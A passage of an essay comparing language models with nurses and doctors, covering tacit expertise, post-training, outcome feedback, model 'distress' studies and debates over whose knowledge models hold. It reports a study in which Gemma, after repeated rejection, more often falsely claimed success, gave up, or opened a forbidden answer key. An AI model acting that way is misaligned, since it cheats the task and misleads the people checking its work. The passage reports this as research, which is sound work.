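Professionals also learn by talking with colleagues, and much of that talk is never written down. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example from physics. Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. One said it was professionally done, but they recognised it as fringe science and didn't pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking in small groups of experts, which models don't join.

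Hospital staff have similar conversations. At the change of shift, one nurse may tell another that the man in bed four says "a bit sore" when he is in agony. Missing these conversations also has some benefit, because staff can also tell each other which patients they consider moaners.

Collins and Thorne think speech technology could narrow this difference. A model might learn by listening to a group of physicists talk, as Collins did over 45 years. But people learn through a structured series of groups, from family to school to apprenticeship, and Collins lacked the general training in physics that his hosts had. Collins and Thorne also warn that a model that learned from all kinds of speech would be very hard to control, because scientists keep their discussions useful partly by limiting who takes part.

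Collins had earlier traced the problem to infancy. He speculates that babies get their first idea of truth when their parents call the same object by the same name every time, and that moral understanding grows from this. Language models instead begin with written language, which children learn at school, and they learn from an internet full of contradictory opinions. To show that consciousness isn't the issue, he imagines a newborn who can read and has only the internet to learn from. The baby would be conscious but, he thinks, would form no stable picture of the world either.

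This is milder than Collins's earlier view that computers could not be socialised at all. He now thinks recent systems come much closer to human socialisation, and that better speech and object recognition might give them an equivalent of early childhood. His account of babies is speculative, as he says, and it doesn't rule out making up for a late start. Developers use post-training partly to do this, and he describes it as socialising the model after the fact.

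Post-training can change how a model responds to a troubled person. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from someone who said they had stopped talking to most people because the AI understood them better. Before post-training, the model's reply expressed honour at the person's trust as well as concern. The reply after post-training plainly called cutting off family a warning sign.

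Anthropic sees some analogy between shaping Claude and raising a child, but says it has much greater influence than a parent and a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out. That incentive is a reason for caution about any model that seems deeply understanding, since a company may profit from that impression whether or not it is accurate.

### Finding out what happened, and answering for it

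Doctors often don't find out whether they were right, especially about what a patient wanted, so they differ less from models in this respect than it first appears. Feedback on outcomes could reduce the difference further.

Most feedback in post-training is about the answer rather than the patient. Raters choose the reply they prefer, and they may prefer a reply about chemotherapy that is bad advice. Developers could instead use records like those from the trials in which patients reported their symptoms every week. The model would predict a patient's next report, and the training procedure would correct it using the actual report. This might give the model more systematic feedback on symptoms than most doctors get, but only on what the forms covered, so a patient's fear of being a burden might never appear in it.

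Being responsible for a mistake is different from learning about it. A nurse who gives the wrong dose may lose her job, and may remember the patient for the rest of her life. In *Emotional Cost Functions for AI Safety*, Mopgar (2026) tries to give models something similar. The model writes a first-person account of what a loss meant, and the program includes this account in every later prompt. In trading scenarios, models with such an account accepted suitable moderate risks 90% to 100% of the time, while models given only numerical penalties refused them 90% of the time.

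The result may show only that models make better use of words than of numbers. The losses were also descriptions that the program supplied, so the model was learning from one more account. When a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the hospital and the developer can be held responsible, and better feedback on outcomes won't shift that responsibility to the model.

### Do models tire of listening?

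*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that language models scored lower than people on affective empathy, and suggested that this lets them give consistent support without the risk of "emotional fatigue". The suggestion is plausible, because a model has no body to exhaust and normally begins each new conversation from the same weights. But some models show something like distress within a conversation.

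In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models puzzles and other questions and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model then scored each reply for frustration, from 0 to 10. Over eight turns with an impossible puzzle, the average score for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, rose from 1.5 to 5.5. Some replies ended in pleas and capital letters. Google's Gemini models also gave distressed replies, but Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo models hardly ever did.

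Post-training seems to explain much of the difference between the models. Before it, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo wrote distressed text at similar rates. Afterwards, Gemma wrote more of it and the other two wrote less. Further training on only 280 pairs of distressed and calm replies cut Gemma's highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. Hospitals have no comparable way to change how their nurses respond.

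Jhaveri and colleagues tested the same Gemma model in situations that included a distressed user in crisis, which is closer to a nurse's work. They compared each conversation with a neutral one of the same form.

| Situation | Rejections | Frustration | Frustration in the neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| A hostile user who keeps changing the goal | 7 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
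| A user in crisis | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Rejection affected the model's language far more than someone else's suffering did. This recalls the argument that much compassion fatigue is ordinary occupational stress, but frustration is a poor measure of how a listener responds to a person in crisis. A measure of desperation in the model's internal activity was highest in the crisis conversations. That measure may partly reflect the user's desperation, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents its own character's emotions and other people's with much the same patterns.

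Whatever these states are, they don't seem to build up over a career. In the tests by Jhaveri and colleagues, frustrated language almost disappeared after one neutral message, although the model's answers to a mood questionnaire remained more negative. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in Claude. Its emotion patterns followed whichever emotion mattered for the next few words, though the model could look back at earlier parts of the conversation. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but in the model the pattern for sadness may instead reappear each time sadness is relevant.

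What a model reads earlier in a conversation can still affect how it responds later. Gemma misbehaved in 65% of tests after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. The misbehavior included falsely claiming success and giving up, but almost all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Hearing about suffering may not have a comparable effect, and Gemma is unusually prone to distress. But a model that has just processed fifty accounts of agony might rate the pain in the next one lower, as people do after watching faces in strong pain. Researchers could test this by having the model rate the same account with and without the other fifty. If the earlier accounts do lower its rating, starting a new conversation should undo the effect.

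### Whose knowledge is it?

Collins and Thorne think comparing a model with a nurse gives the model too much credit. They believe "the intelligence is in the humans", and that models seem to get smarter mainly because people write down more of what they have worked out.

To test this, Collins and Thorne changed a well-known puzzle. In the original, one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks a box, and the host opens another to reveal a goat and offers a chance to switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In April 2025, all 20 of the models they tested advised switching, and none considered the value of the prizes, whereas all ten people whose answers they counted did consider it.

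A model that answers as if a starving person wants a car makes the sort of mistake doctors made when they assumed that most breast cancer patients would put keeping the breast first. But Collins and Thorne's comparison of models with people exaggerates the difference. They left out four other human replies, two of which were a bare yes or no, from people who may also have missed the point about goats. They had also just explained the original puzzle to the human participants, who may therefore have looked for what was new, and the models are now old.

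Collins and Thorne expected later models to answer the puzzle correctly once people had discussed it or developers had added the answer. Their explanation is hard to test with a published puzzle, because they could attribute any later success to human writing. It also doesn't cover problems that a model solves before any person has. They accept that better design and training improve models too, so they disagree with other researchers partly about how much of the improvement comes from people's writing.

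Farrell and colleagues also object to treating large models as intelligent agents, but they compare them with writing, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what others know. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know about a product, and a model summarises an enormous body of writing, losing some detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. By the same reasoning, a widow who asks how to get through the first night is getting help from earlier widows, and asking whether the chatbot understands her is as misplaced as asking whether a library does.

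Farrell and colleagues describe models that only reorganise what others recorded. This is a fair account of where a model's knowledge comes from, but a less convincing reason to deny that it has any, because a nurse also learned most of what she knows about dying from other people. Farrell and colleagues would answer that she, unlike those models, can perceive the world, act on it and revise her beliefs. But a model can also estimate how severe a stranger's symptoms are from an interview it has not seen before, which a library catalogue cannot do. The contrast between nurse and model has weakened further since 2025, as developers have built models into systems that act, check the results and try again.

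On the cultural technology view, the supply of accounts also matters. Farrell and colleagues describe an old conflict over price between people who produce information and people who distribute it, though each group needs the other. Carers on a dementia forum write accounts without pay, partly because other carers read and answer them. If carers start asking a chatbot instead, fewer may write down what they learned about a care home or a stove, and later models will have less to learn from.
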